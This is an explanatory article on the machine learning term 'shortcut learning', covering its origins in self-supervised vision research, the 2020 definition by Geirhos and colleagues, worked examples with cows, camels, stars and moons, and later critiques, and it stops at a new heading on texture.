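# Shortcut learning: the origin, definition and use of a term in machine learning research

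## How an image classifier is trained and tested

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model bases its answers on something its makers did not intend it to use. A model trained to recognise cows in photographs may rely on grass, since most photographs of cows include it. It will then do well on most new photographs but badly on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) established the term and argued that many seemingly unrelated failures were cases of this problem. The problem matters because standard tests do not catch it, and because hospitals and companies want to use such models where mistakes have serious consequences. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, names shortcut learning as one possible reason why models that rival experienced radiologists still do poorly on unfamiliar data. *SHORTKIT-ML*,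 also from 2026, states that a shortcut in a large pre-trained medical model can pass into the many tools that developers build on it.

### Learning a rule from labelled photographs

A classifier takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of categories. The MIT lecture notes *Classification Fundamentals* define it as a function h: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible labels. For an image classifier, the input is a photograph, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each point. The label, usually supplied by a person, is the correct category for the photograph, such as "cow" or "camel". Researchers also call h a decision rule, a term that covers any method of getting from input to answer, whether or not the method is sensible.

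A feature is a property of the input that a decision rule can use, such as a patch of green, the outline of a hump, or a bright mark in the corner of an X-ray. Engineers once chose features by hand. A deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called weights, forms its own features from the raw image during training. Its makers supply the photographs and labels but do not specify which property of a photograph makes its label correct, and for most interesting tasks they could not specify it.

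Training means adjusting the weights until the network's answers fit the labels. That takes a measure of how bad a given answer is, and this measure is the loss. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Averaged over N training examples, it gives the share of mistakes on the training data, or empirical risk:

L_S(h) = (number of training examples with h(x) ≠ y) / N

The makers of a classifier h want to minimise its risk, L(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y), which is the probability of a mistake on a new example. Here P is the distribution of the data, or how often each combination of image and label occurs. Nobody knows P, so training minimises the error on the training examples instead. According to MIT's notes, this substitution assumes that P stays fixed and that the training data represent it well.

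The number of mistakes is very hard to minimise directly, so engineers use a smoother substitute, usually cross-entropy for classification. The network gives each label a probability, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent takes a few examples at a time, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

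The loss does not depend on how the network reached its answer. It is the same for a correct "cow" whether the network relied on the animal or the meadow. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues therefore argued in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that a machine which minimises training error will absorb every correlation in its training data, including those that come from how the data was collected.

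### Testing on held-out data

A low training loss alone is little evidence that a classifier will work on new images. A table that stores 100 photographs with their labels makes no mistakes on those photographs but has no label for any other. A rule that fits the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind has overfitted.

The standard protection is to split the data at random before training. Researchers use the larger part, the training set, to adjust the weights, and hold back the rest, the test set, until the end. Many teams keep a third part for choosing settings, and in medicine they put all the images of one patient in the same part. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls holding out a test set the "one simple trick" the field depends on. It works less well for models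 trained on text from the whole internet, since an outside tester cannot know what text was used in training.

The photographs are split at random, so the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and a test on them is an i.i.d. test. It detects overfitting well, because memorised answers don't help a classifier label new photographs. But any peculiarity that runs through the whole collection appears in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that relies on it still passes the test.

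The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that wanted a roadside detector for self-driving cars and added training images from a video game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. The images were split at random into training and test sets, but the test could not reveal the problem because none of the test images showed a real roadside.

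Arjovsky and colleagues go further and blame the shuffling itself. Data often come in batches from different places, instruments or people, and comparing the batches shows which patterns hold across them. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would contain similar writers. This made the test fair in one sense, but it discarded information about what stays constant from one writer to another.

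The alternative is an o.o.d. (out-of-distribution) test, which uses examples that differ from the training data in some systematic way, such as cows on beaches. A useful o.o.d. test changes the circumstances but keeps the task the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" is now called a "dog". No method could prepare for that, so we would learn nothing about a model from its failure on such a test.

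### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. Researchers have since run real experiments with animals and backgrounds, but every number in this example is invented, to make the mechanism easier to see.

A training set might contain 100 photographs, 50 of cows and 50 of camels. Of the cows, 45 stand on grass and 5 on sand, while 45 of the camels stand on sand and 5 on grass. Two decision rules could be used to classify these photographs. The background rule labels a photograph "cow" if the ground is grass and "camel" if it is sand. The animal rule uses the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time on either background. It fails when, for example, the animal is far away or half hidden.

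The background rule gets the 45 cows on grass and the 45 camels on sand right and the other 10 photographs wrong, so it scores 90%. It scores 90% again on a new test set with the same mix. In a balanced test set, with half of each species on each background, the background doesn't help identify the animal, and the rule scores 50%, the same as guessing at random. If the backgrounds are swapped, so that 45 of the 50 cows stand on sand and 45 of the 50 camels on grass, the rule scores 10%. The animal rule scores 85% in every case.

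| Test set | Cows on grass / on sand | Camels on grass / on sand | Background rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 45 / 5 | 5 / 45 | 90% | 85% |
| Balanced | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 50% | 85% |
| Swapped | 5 / 45 | 45 / 5 | 10% | 85% |

Training should favour the background rule, which makes 10 errors against the animal rule's 15. It also has the lower cross-entropy loss. If each rule gives its answers a probability equal to its accuracy, 0.90 for the background rule and 0.85 for the animal rule, the average losses are about 0.33 and 0.42. Using the background therefore lowers the loss in this example, whereas *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) makes the milder point that background colour is a very easy signal and that using it "barely hurts the loss".

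A network can use both cues, and training with cross-entropy encourages this. On the training data, the background favours the correct animal by odds of 9 to 1, and the shape favours it by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. When the cues agree, the best combination multiplies the odds and gives a very confident answer. When they conflict, it follows the background, which is always the stronger cue. The average loss falls to about 0.22, clearly better than with either rule alone, but every answer is the same as under the background rule, so the scores are still 90%, 50% and 10%. A network can therefore carry a good deal of information about the shape of cows and still classify a cow on sand as a camel.

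Researchers cannot detect any of this with the similar test set. A team that sees 90% will conclude that its classifier recognises cows and camels fairly well, and a team choosing between the two rules will pick the wrong one because it scores 5 points higher. Testing on more photographs from the same source would only make the 90% estimate more precise.

The 10 photographs with the unusual background do show the difference between the two rules. The background rule gets all of them wrong, and the animal rule would get 8 or 9 right. But the average hides this difference, and to look at those photographs separately, somebody must first suspect that the background matters and sort the photographs by it. If all the cows had stood on grass and all the camels on sand, sorting would not help, because a perfect rule for shape and a perfect rule for ground would give the same answer for every photograph.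 Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that i.i.d. tests cannot distinguish between rules that all fit the data. The training data also gives no reason to expect the intended rule, as three of the same researchers wrote in The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an informal version of their argument.

Only the balanced and swapped sets, both o.o.d. tests, expose the background rule. The pattern in the table is common. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes models that are accurate on average but no better than random guessing where the correlation is absent or reversed. The invented rule does even worse than guessing on the swapped set because it always uses the background to choose a label.

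The result depends on the numbers in the example. If the animal rule had been right 95% of the time, it would have made fewer mistakes than the other rule. The example also assumes that a network can learn both cues equally easily, but real networks often learn some features much more easily than others.

### Prevalence and AUC

Accuracy was a fair measure for cows and camels because there were equal numbers of each. In medicine, the groups are seldom equal in size. If 1 patient in 100 has a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but misses every patient who has the disease.

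The prevalence of a disease is the share of a group that has it, and it affects how strongly any piece of evidence points to the disease. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, repeat an illustration from Germany's public health institute. A rapid test for the coronavirus detects 80% of infected people and correctly clears 98% of the uninfected. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, the test gives 4 true positives and about 200 false ones, so a positive result is right only 2.0% of the time. If 1,000 in 10,000 are infected, the same test gives 800 true positives and 180 false ones, and a positive result is right 81.6% of the time. Knowing which group a patient comes from is therefore informative even before anyone examines the patient, and a classifier can use that knowledge as much as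 a doctor can.

To avoid the problem with plain accuracy, medical studies usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of sick patients that a model flags against the share of healthy patients that it flags by mistake, at every possible cut-off. Google's tutorial *Classification* explains the area more simply as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a model gives two sick patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking 0.5. The program that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate, but its AUC is also 0.5 because it ranks all patients equally.

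AUC is still measured on a particular test set, though, and a shortcut can raise it just as grass raised the accuracy of the background rule. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet without detecting the disease. A shortcut can also arise when a disease is more common in one source of data than in another. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with far more pneumonia than the other. Sorting the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

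## Where the term came from

Computer vision researchers were writing about "shortcuts" five years before "shortcut learning" became an established term. They encountered them while trying to train networks without labels, which are expensive to collect. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on a puzzle whose answer the computer already has, such as reordering the cut-up pieces of a photograph. Researchers call the puzzle a pretext task because they don't need the solution itself. They hope that the network must learn something about objects to solve it, and that they can then reuse its features for a real task with few labels. A shortcut was a way to solve the puzzle without learning about objects.

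### Image patches and the camera lens

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut pairs of square patches from photographs and trained a network to predict which of eight neighbouring positions the second patch occupied relative to the first. Recognising the objects helps with this task, since someone who recognises a cat's face and a cat's ear can tell that the ear goes on top. They trained the network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, without using the labels.

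They warned that a network might use "trivial" shortcuts instead. When two patches touch, a line or texture that crosses the border can show how they fit together. So they left a gap of 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide. They also moved each patch by up to 7 pixels at random, because a long straight line can still show how the patches fit together across a gap.

These precautions were not enough. The trained network represented some pairs of patches as similar even though they had nothing in common except their place in the photograph. The cause was chromatic aberration, a flaw in camera lenses. A lens bends light of different colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the picture slightly towards the centre, relative to the red and blue parts.

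The three colours line up at the centre of the photograph. Further out, green is shifted towards the centre, and the shift grows with distance. If the green image were 0.4% too small (an invented figure), it would be off by half a pixel at 125 pixels from the centre and by a whole pixel at 250. Edges then have a green fringe on one side and a magenta (red plus blue) fringe on the other. In a patch from the top left corner, green is shifted down and to the right. The direction of the shift points to the centre of the photograph, and its size indicates how far away the centre is. A network that detects the shift can locate each patch within the photograph and solve the puzzle by comparing the two locations, whatever the patches show.

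To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict the position of a single patch. It was not very accurate overall, but on the tenth of the photographs where it did best, its average error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best tenth makes the network look more accurate than it was, so the effect of correcting the colours is more telling. The correction raised the error on the best tenth to 0.321, removing a little over half of the advantage.

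That correction took out the difference between green and magenta. Each pixel is a row of three numbers for red, green and blue, and a = [−1, 2, −1] is the direction from magenta to green. They multiplied every pixel by

B = I − aᵀa / (aaᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the pixel unchanged. The second term subtracts whatever part of the colour lies along a. Pure green (0, 1, 0) becomes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and pure magenta (1, 0, 1) becomes (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both are greys, so the fringes no longer differ in hue.

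Their other, cruder remedy was to keep one randomly chosen colour channel of each patch and replace the other two with faint noise, so that the network could not compare channels. The two remedies worked about equally well. When Doersch and colleagues reused the networks to find objects in photographs, the networks scored 45.7 and 46.3 out of 100, compared with 39.8 for a similar network that had not trained on the puzzle.

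### From "shortcuts" to "shortcut learning"

A year later, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) defined the word explicitly in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*. They wrote that shortcuts exploit information that is useful for the pretext task but not for the target task, such as detecting objects. Their network had to reorder shuffled tiles, and they found that it could do so using the colour fringes, edges that continue from one tile to the next, or the similar brightness and contrast of neighbouring tiles. They had to counter each shortcut separately. They rescaled every tile to the same average brightness and contrast, and cut the tiles from random places within larger cells. To deal with the fringes, they cropped the photographs, turned 30% of them grey and shifted the colour channels by up to 2 pixels.

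Researchers did not settle on the term immediately. *Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning with Space-Time Cubic Puzzles* (2018) covers the same lens problem under the heading "Avoiding Trivial Learning". By 2019 "shortcut" was familiar enough for *Video Representation Learning by Dense Predictive Coding* (2019) to describe convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, as "notoriously known for learning shortcuts". One of the shortcuts it describes comes from batch normalisation, a routine training step, rather than from the images. Batch normalisation rescales each example using statistics from the other examples in its batch, and those statistics can help a network with the pretext task.

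Researchers in natural language processing had also used the word. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) applied it to questions that were meant to require two steps of reasoning but that a model could answer in one by matching words.

The earliest known use of the exact phrase "shortcut learning" is in *Self-supervised visual feature learning with curriculum*, a preprint by Keshav and Delattre (2020) whose first version is dated 16 January 2020. Reviewing earlier work, they remark that remedies for shortcuts "helped overcoming the shortcut learning", but they do not define the phrase or discuss it further. Because these remedies also destroy useful information in the image, they started with easy puzzles and cropped the pieces more heavily as training went on. An earlier use could easily exist, since "learning shortcuts" was already in print.

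A month later Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, sought an alternative to handmade remedies, which only work once somebody has found the shortcut. They trained a second network, the "lens", to make small changes to the images that made the pretext task harder. They assumed that the features a network exploits first are also the easiest for the lens to remove. They credit Doersch and colleagues with the first discussion of shortcuts, as does *Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics* (2020), which appeared that April and uses "shortcuts" as the ordinary name for such solutions.

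### The paper by Geirhos and colleagues

Geirhos and colleagues posted their preprint in the same month, April 2020. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version that November (volume 2, pages 665–673) as a Perspective, a type of article that argues for a view instead of reporting a new body of experiments. Robert Geirhos and Claudio Michaelis, two doctoral students in Tübingen, started the project, and Geirhos led it. The seven authors came from Tübingen and Toronto.

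Keshav and Delattre may have been the first to use the phrase "shortcut learning", but Geirhos and colleagues turned a practical nuisance in one area of computer vision into a general concept. They wrote that it was in principle "not a novel phenomenon", and they cite the paper by Minderer and colleagues, so they knew of the older use of the word. For Noroozi and Favaro, a shortcut solved the pretext task but caused trouble when researchers used the features for a different task. In the 2020 paper, a shortcut can be a decision rule for any task, and it fails when the test conditions get harder. This broader definition let Geirhos and colleagues include failures to recognize cows on beaches, language models that rely on single words, and a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing.

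They listed five older names under which researchers had worked on the problem:

- covariate shift, a change in how common different inputs are between training and use
- anti-causal learning, which means predicting a cause from its effects, as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms
- dataset bias, the peculiarities a collection of data owes to the way people assembled it
- the tank legend
- the Clever Hans effect

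These terms differ in meaning, and the last two refer to stories about particular events. For dataset bias, they cite a 2011 paper by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros. Efros later worked on the image patches.

### The horse, the rats and the tanks

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a mathematics teacher who showed it around Germany. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a vet and a circus manager, found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described tests that varied whether the horse could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when it could not. It also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly tensed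 slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when the horse reached it, and that the horse stopped tapping when they relaxed.

Clever Hans is by far the best documented of the stories. Pfungst published a book on the case in 1907, translated into English in 1911, which describes how he varied one condition at a time. Hiding the questioner worked much like an out-of-distribution test, since it removed the cue the horse relied on.

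Geirhos and colleagues also describe laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the different paints, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The evidence for this story is thin, since it comes from a conversation that co-author Felix Wichmann had with the researcher Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s. Rawlins confirmed it by email in 2019.

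The tank story is even less well supported. In a common version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It classified every held-back photograph correctly but did no better than chance on a new set. Somebody then noticed that the tank pictures showed cloudy days and the others sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the tank story and concludes that it probably never happened. The versions differ on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether the network had learned to recognize clouds, shadows, the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film. In some the researchers discover the mistake within hours, in others in front of a military audience. No version leads back to an original report. The earliest full account in print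 that Branwen found is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which reverses the weather and calls the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book that year without calling it a legend. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* describes a separate search, which turned up a promising dataset that he had to rule out because the story was already in print in 1992.

The tank story has some real history behind it. In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a system that recognised tanks in aerial photographs. By Kanal's account it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and one of the processing steps they studied removed differences in overall brightness, which would have prevented the supposed mistake. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that he had attended a talk on tank recognition in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier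 and suggested that the network was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. As far as anyone knows, nobody checked. Branwen guesses that the talk was about Kanal's system and that Fredkin's suggestion turned into a finding as people retold it. This is plausible, but no document connects the two.

A newer example has also changed in the retelling. In 2016 researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to see whether people would notice. By 2017 a writer was describing the flaw as an accident.

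Branwen also argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger. Modern training usually evens out brightness and alters the images at random, and if dataset bias often made systems useless, people would have plenty of real cases to cite. Branwen interprets Torralba and Efros's results the same way, since a car detector trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% on another collection, a large drop but well short of total failure. This objection applies more to repeating the legend than to the 2020 paper. Geirhos and colleagues cite Branwen's essay and call the story a legend, and one of their main examples is a real, published case, the pneumonia classifier of Zech and colleagues.

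### Uptake since 2020

Medical researchers adopted the term within months. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), a preprint on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays posted on 14 September 2020, uses "shortcut learning" as an established term in its discussion. The journal version appeared in 2021, also in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and a US government website on patient safety listed the study that June. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), also from September 2020, has the subtitle "Exploiting and Preventing Shortcuts". The subtitle is weak evidence of influence from the preprint by Geirhos and colleagues, since "shortcuts" was already a common word in computer vision.

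Two years later, the term was still new to some readers, and older terms remained in use alongside it. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), a workshop paper from June, calls "shortcut feature" a "recently introduced term" and takes its opening example from Geirhos and colleagues. The workshop's name included the older term "Spurious Correlations". *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), from November, equates shortcuts with spurious correlations between image artifacts and diagnoses, and collects the various terms in use so that researchers can find one another's work.

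The term is in regular use in 2026. *SHORTKIT-ML*, published in April, has "shortcut learning" in its full title. By October the term had also been applied to robots that follow instructions given in words. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses it for a robot that does the task suggested by an irrelevant object in view instead of the one it was told to do.

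## The 2020 definition

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that score well on the usual benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". They later specify that a shortcut does well on i.i.d. test data but badly on o.o.d. tests, which reveals a mismatch between the intended solution and the learned one. By this definition, the rule that grass means "cow" is a shortcut, and the grass in a photograph of a cow is a shortcut feature.

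### Stars and moons

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrated the definition with a small experiment. Each image was 200 by 200 pixels and showed a single star or moon. The training set had 2,000 images of each shape, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left quarter and the moons in the top left or bottom right, so a network could get the label from either shape or location.

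A fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, classified all the training images correctly and did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When Geirhos and colleagues then placed 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons at random on the canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%, about the same as guessing, because the network had learned to classify by location.

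They also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. This network averaged the results over all positions, which discards nearly all information about location. It scored 100% on both the training images and the images with random locations.

To say which rules count as shortcuts, they sort decision rules into four sets, each inside the one before:

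1. All decision rules, including useless ones. The rule "star if there is a white pixel" calls every image a star, because the moons are white too.
2. Rules that solve the training data. These include overfitted rules, such as a stored table of the 4,000 training images and their labels.
3. Rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. Shape and location both qualify, and so does counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.
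4. The intended solution, which passes o.o.d. tests as well. Here it is classification by shape.

Shortcuts are the rules in the third set that fail out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) tests. The table gives the calculated score for a program that follows each rule perfectly. "Random size" means that stars and moons cover the same range of areas.

| Decision rule | Training images | New images, same arrangement | Random location | Random size |
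|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stored table of training images | 100% | no answer | no answer | no answer |
| Location | 100% | 100% | about 50% | 100% |
| Number of white pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A network could score 100% on the random-location test, the only o.o.d. test reported for this experiment, just by counting white pixels. The convolutional network is well suited to doing this because it averages over all positions, so its perfect score does not show that it recognised shapes.

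### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to the data and to the way training combines features. Many shortcut opportunities in the data occur naturally, such as the grass that grazing cows usually stand on. One captioning network described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Other opportunities are patterns too subtle for people to notice. More data rarely removes shortcut opportunities, because a larger dataset from the same sources has the same correlations.

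A shortcut opportunity does no harm until a model relies on it. "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" attributes this reliance to discriminative training, the ordinary kind, in which a network learns only to tell categories apart. The network can use any feature that reliably separates the categories in the training data, so it doesn't need to learn what a typical cow looks like. Some networks even base their answer on a single predictive pixel and ignore the rest of the image. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that another, equally reliable signal predicts it too.

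If discriminative training causes shortcut learning, a different kind of training should reduce it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested this idea. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), how likely the image is for each label, and picks the label with the highest p(x | y) p(y). It has to model the whole image, so it must keep learning after it has learned the background.

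They compared the two on five collections of images and text that researchers use to test for shortcuts. On Waterbirds, where the background usually but not always matches the type of bird, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst) was 32.2% with ordinary training and 79.4% with a generative classifier. On tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images, accuracy was 78.3% with ordinary training and 90.8% with a generative classifier. The generative classifiers did better under changed conditions on all five collections, but on online comments their average accuracy on familiar data was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training.

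This is good support for the 2020 account, but some of the gain on images may come from the architecture rather than the training objective. Li and colleagues compared diffusion models, which generate pictures, with standard image classifiers that have a different architecture. Geirhos and colleagues themselves warned that learning to generate data does not by itself produce features that work out of distribution.

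### Rats, students and Morgan's Canon

The rats, which smelled the paint instead of seeing its colour, fit the definition well. Psychologists call this unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from this example that people tend to assume an animal or machine that performs like a human must solve the problem as a human would.

The paper's other parallel is an invented story about two history students. Alice has spent weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, but the exam asks whether he had 19, 34 or 40 elephants. Bob, who has learned by rote, gets the better grade. Educational researchers call Bob's approach surface learning, and find that it helps in multiple-choice exams but typically fails when students have to write essays, which correspond here to an o.o.d. test.

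In the preprint, Bob has memorised the whole chapter, which looks more like overfitting than a shortcut. In the version that Geirhos and colleagues published in November 2020, he has learned only dates and numbers. That is a better analogy, since he relies on a narrow part of the material that happens to be enough for this exam. Rats, students and neural networks show the same pattern of results, a good score followed by a sharp drop when the test changes, but neither parallel is evidence that they fail through the same mechanism.

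In 1894, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed that people should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. Geirhos and colleagues adapt this rule as "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", under which researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut can account for its results. In practice, this means checking how well a deliberately limited model can do. If a program can answer questions about a film without access to the film, a high score on those questions is weak evidence that another program understands films.

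Such a check only reveals a shortcut opportunity, though, and the other program may still have used the film. Researchers can use the canon to decide who has to supply the evidence, but not to settle what a given network does. Geirhos and colleagues state that they do not mean networks are incapable of high-level abilities.

### Whose intention?

The definition depends on an intended solution, which Geirhos and colleagues grant is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". If the task had been to say which diagonal of the canvas the shape lay on, the fully connected network would have learned the intended solution and the convolutional network would have learned a shortcut, even with the same training images and weights. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, makes the same point with photographs of birds. If people want to sort the photographs by habitat,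 the background becomes the relevant feature and the bird's characteristics become spurious.

They reply that people usually have clear expectations, and nearly everybody would sort stars and moons by shape. For complex problems nobody can write down the intended solution, but that is why people use machine learning. This seems fair, since whether software has a bug also depends on what its makers wanted it to do, and programmers still find the word "bug" useful.

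Because the definition depends on what was intended, no method can identify a shortcut from the data and the network alone. Somebody has to say what the intention was, and sometimes nobody knows. If a network detected a disease from a sign in X-rays that no radiologist had ever used, the sign might be a shortcut or a discovery. Human practice can't always settle the question because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, we may want a machine to do better than people in medicine.

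Placing the intended solution among the rules that pass the i.i.d. test creates a separate problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two situations. In one, the intended rule cannot get the best score on the training distribution. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, in which case the most accurate rule for those photographs has to use the ink. The invented example of cows and camels also belongs here, because the animal rule scored 85% and the background rule 90%.

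In the other situation, several rules score equally well, and the training data provide no basis for choosing among them. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Stars and moons are a clear example, since shape and location both gave perfect scores. The nested sets describe underspecification well, but they fit the ink marks only if "passing" an i.i.d. test means scoring reasonably well rather than as well as possible. In practice, engineers can steer the stars-and-moons network towards shape without reducing i.i.d. accuracy, whereas removing the ink marks will probably lower the score that a team sees on its own data.

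### Which tests count?

The location rule for stars and moons fails a test in which locations are random but passes one in which sizes are random, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on the test. The same is true of benchmarks used in research. Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits coloured so that the colour predicts the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy on test sets where colour still pointed to the right label, but did poorly on the one where the relationship was reversed.

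In the published version, Geirhos and colleagues specify that the intended solution does well on "all relevant o.o.d. test sets". "Relevant" is needed because any rule fails some test. A network that recognised cows perfectly by shape would still fail in thick fog, but that wouldn't make its rule a shortcut. They give three conditions for a good o.o.d. test. The data must clearly differ from the training data, the test must have a well-defined intended solution, and most current models should struggle with it. They mention white noise as a bad test for a network trained on photographs, since it has no correct label.

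The requirement that current models struggle is practical, since researchers have limited time and many possible tests are uninteresting. But it also means that a test can stop being good as models improve, even if the test itself doesn't change. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, and give the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning. After language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers examined it more closely and found more shortcut opportunities than its makers had expected. In the essay for The Gradient, three of the group propose a "rolling benchmark" that becomes harder as models improve.

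Later work suggests that badly chosen tests are common. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, many popular o.o.d. benchmarks leave the harmful correlations intact, which would explain why ordinary training often scores best on them. Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched o.o.d. test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Such a search will usually find something, but the images in these subsets had recognisable features in common, and some subsets made up over half of the test set.

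The definition is harder to apply to a shortcut that works in every existing test set. Suppose every hospital in a country put the same mark on the X-rays of its sickest patients. A network that relied on the mark would pass a test at any of these hospitals. If "fail" refers only to tests that somebody has carried out, the network would count as having learned a shortcut only once somebody tested it with the marks covered. It makes more sense to count tests that somebody could carry out. The preprint supports this reading, since Geirhos and colleagues wrote in it that "By itself, generalisation is not a part of shortcut learning" and that failures are merely how people usually discover shortcuts. The published version omits the quoted sentence.

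But if failing a possible test is enough, requiring failure adds very little to the definition. The relevant tests are then those in which the intended solution works and the learned rule may not, so a shortcut is an accurate rule that relies on something other than what people intended. Failing an out-of-distribution test is good evidence of a shortcut, but it should not be part of the definition.

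Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, arguing that a definition based on changes in the data cannot separate harmful features from harmless ones. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell coats from dresses. Above each picture of clothing they put a second picture that also matched the label perfectly during training. When the second picture was a handwritten digit, the network scored 99.95% on new images of the same kind but only 50.75% once they blanked out the digit. When it was an aeroplane or a car, which is harder for a network to classify than clothing, the network ignored it and still scored 98.95% after they blanked it out.

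The same feature can also harm one network and not another. Murali and colleagues give the example of a white patch whose position predicts the label, which misleads a network that is sensitive to location but not one that ignores it. Their objection holds against the 2020 definition of a shortcut feature, which does not mention any particular model, but is weaker against the definition of a shortcut as a decision rule. The aeroplanes were a shortcut opportunity, but the network did not learn the corresponding rule. Geirhos and colleagues allow for this in their diagram of the nested sets, which shows that different models can learn different rules.

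### Is texture a shortcut?

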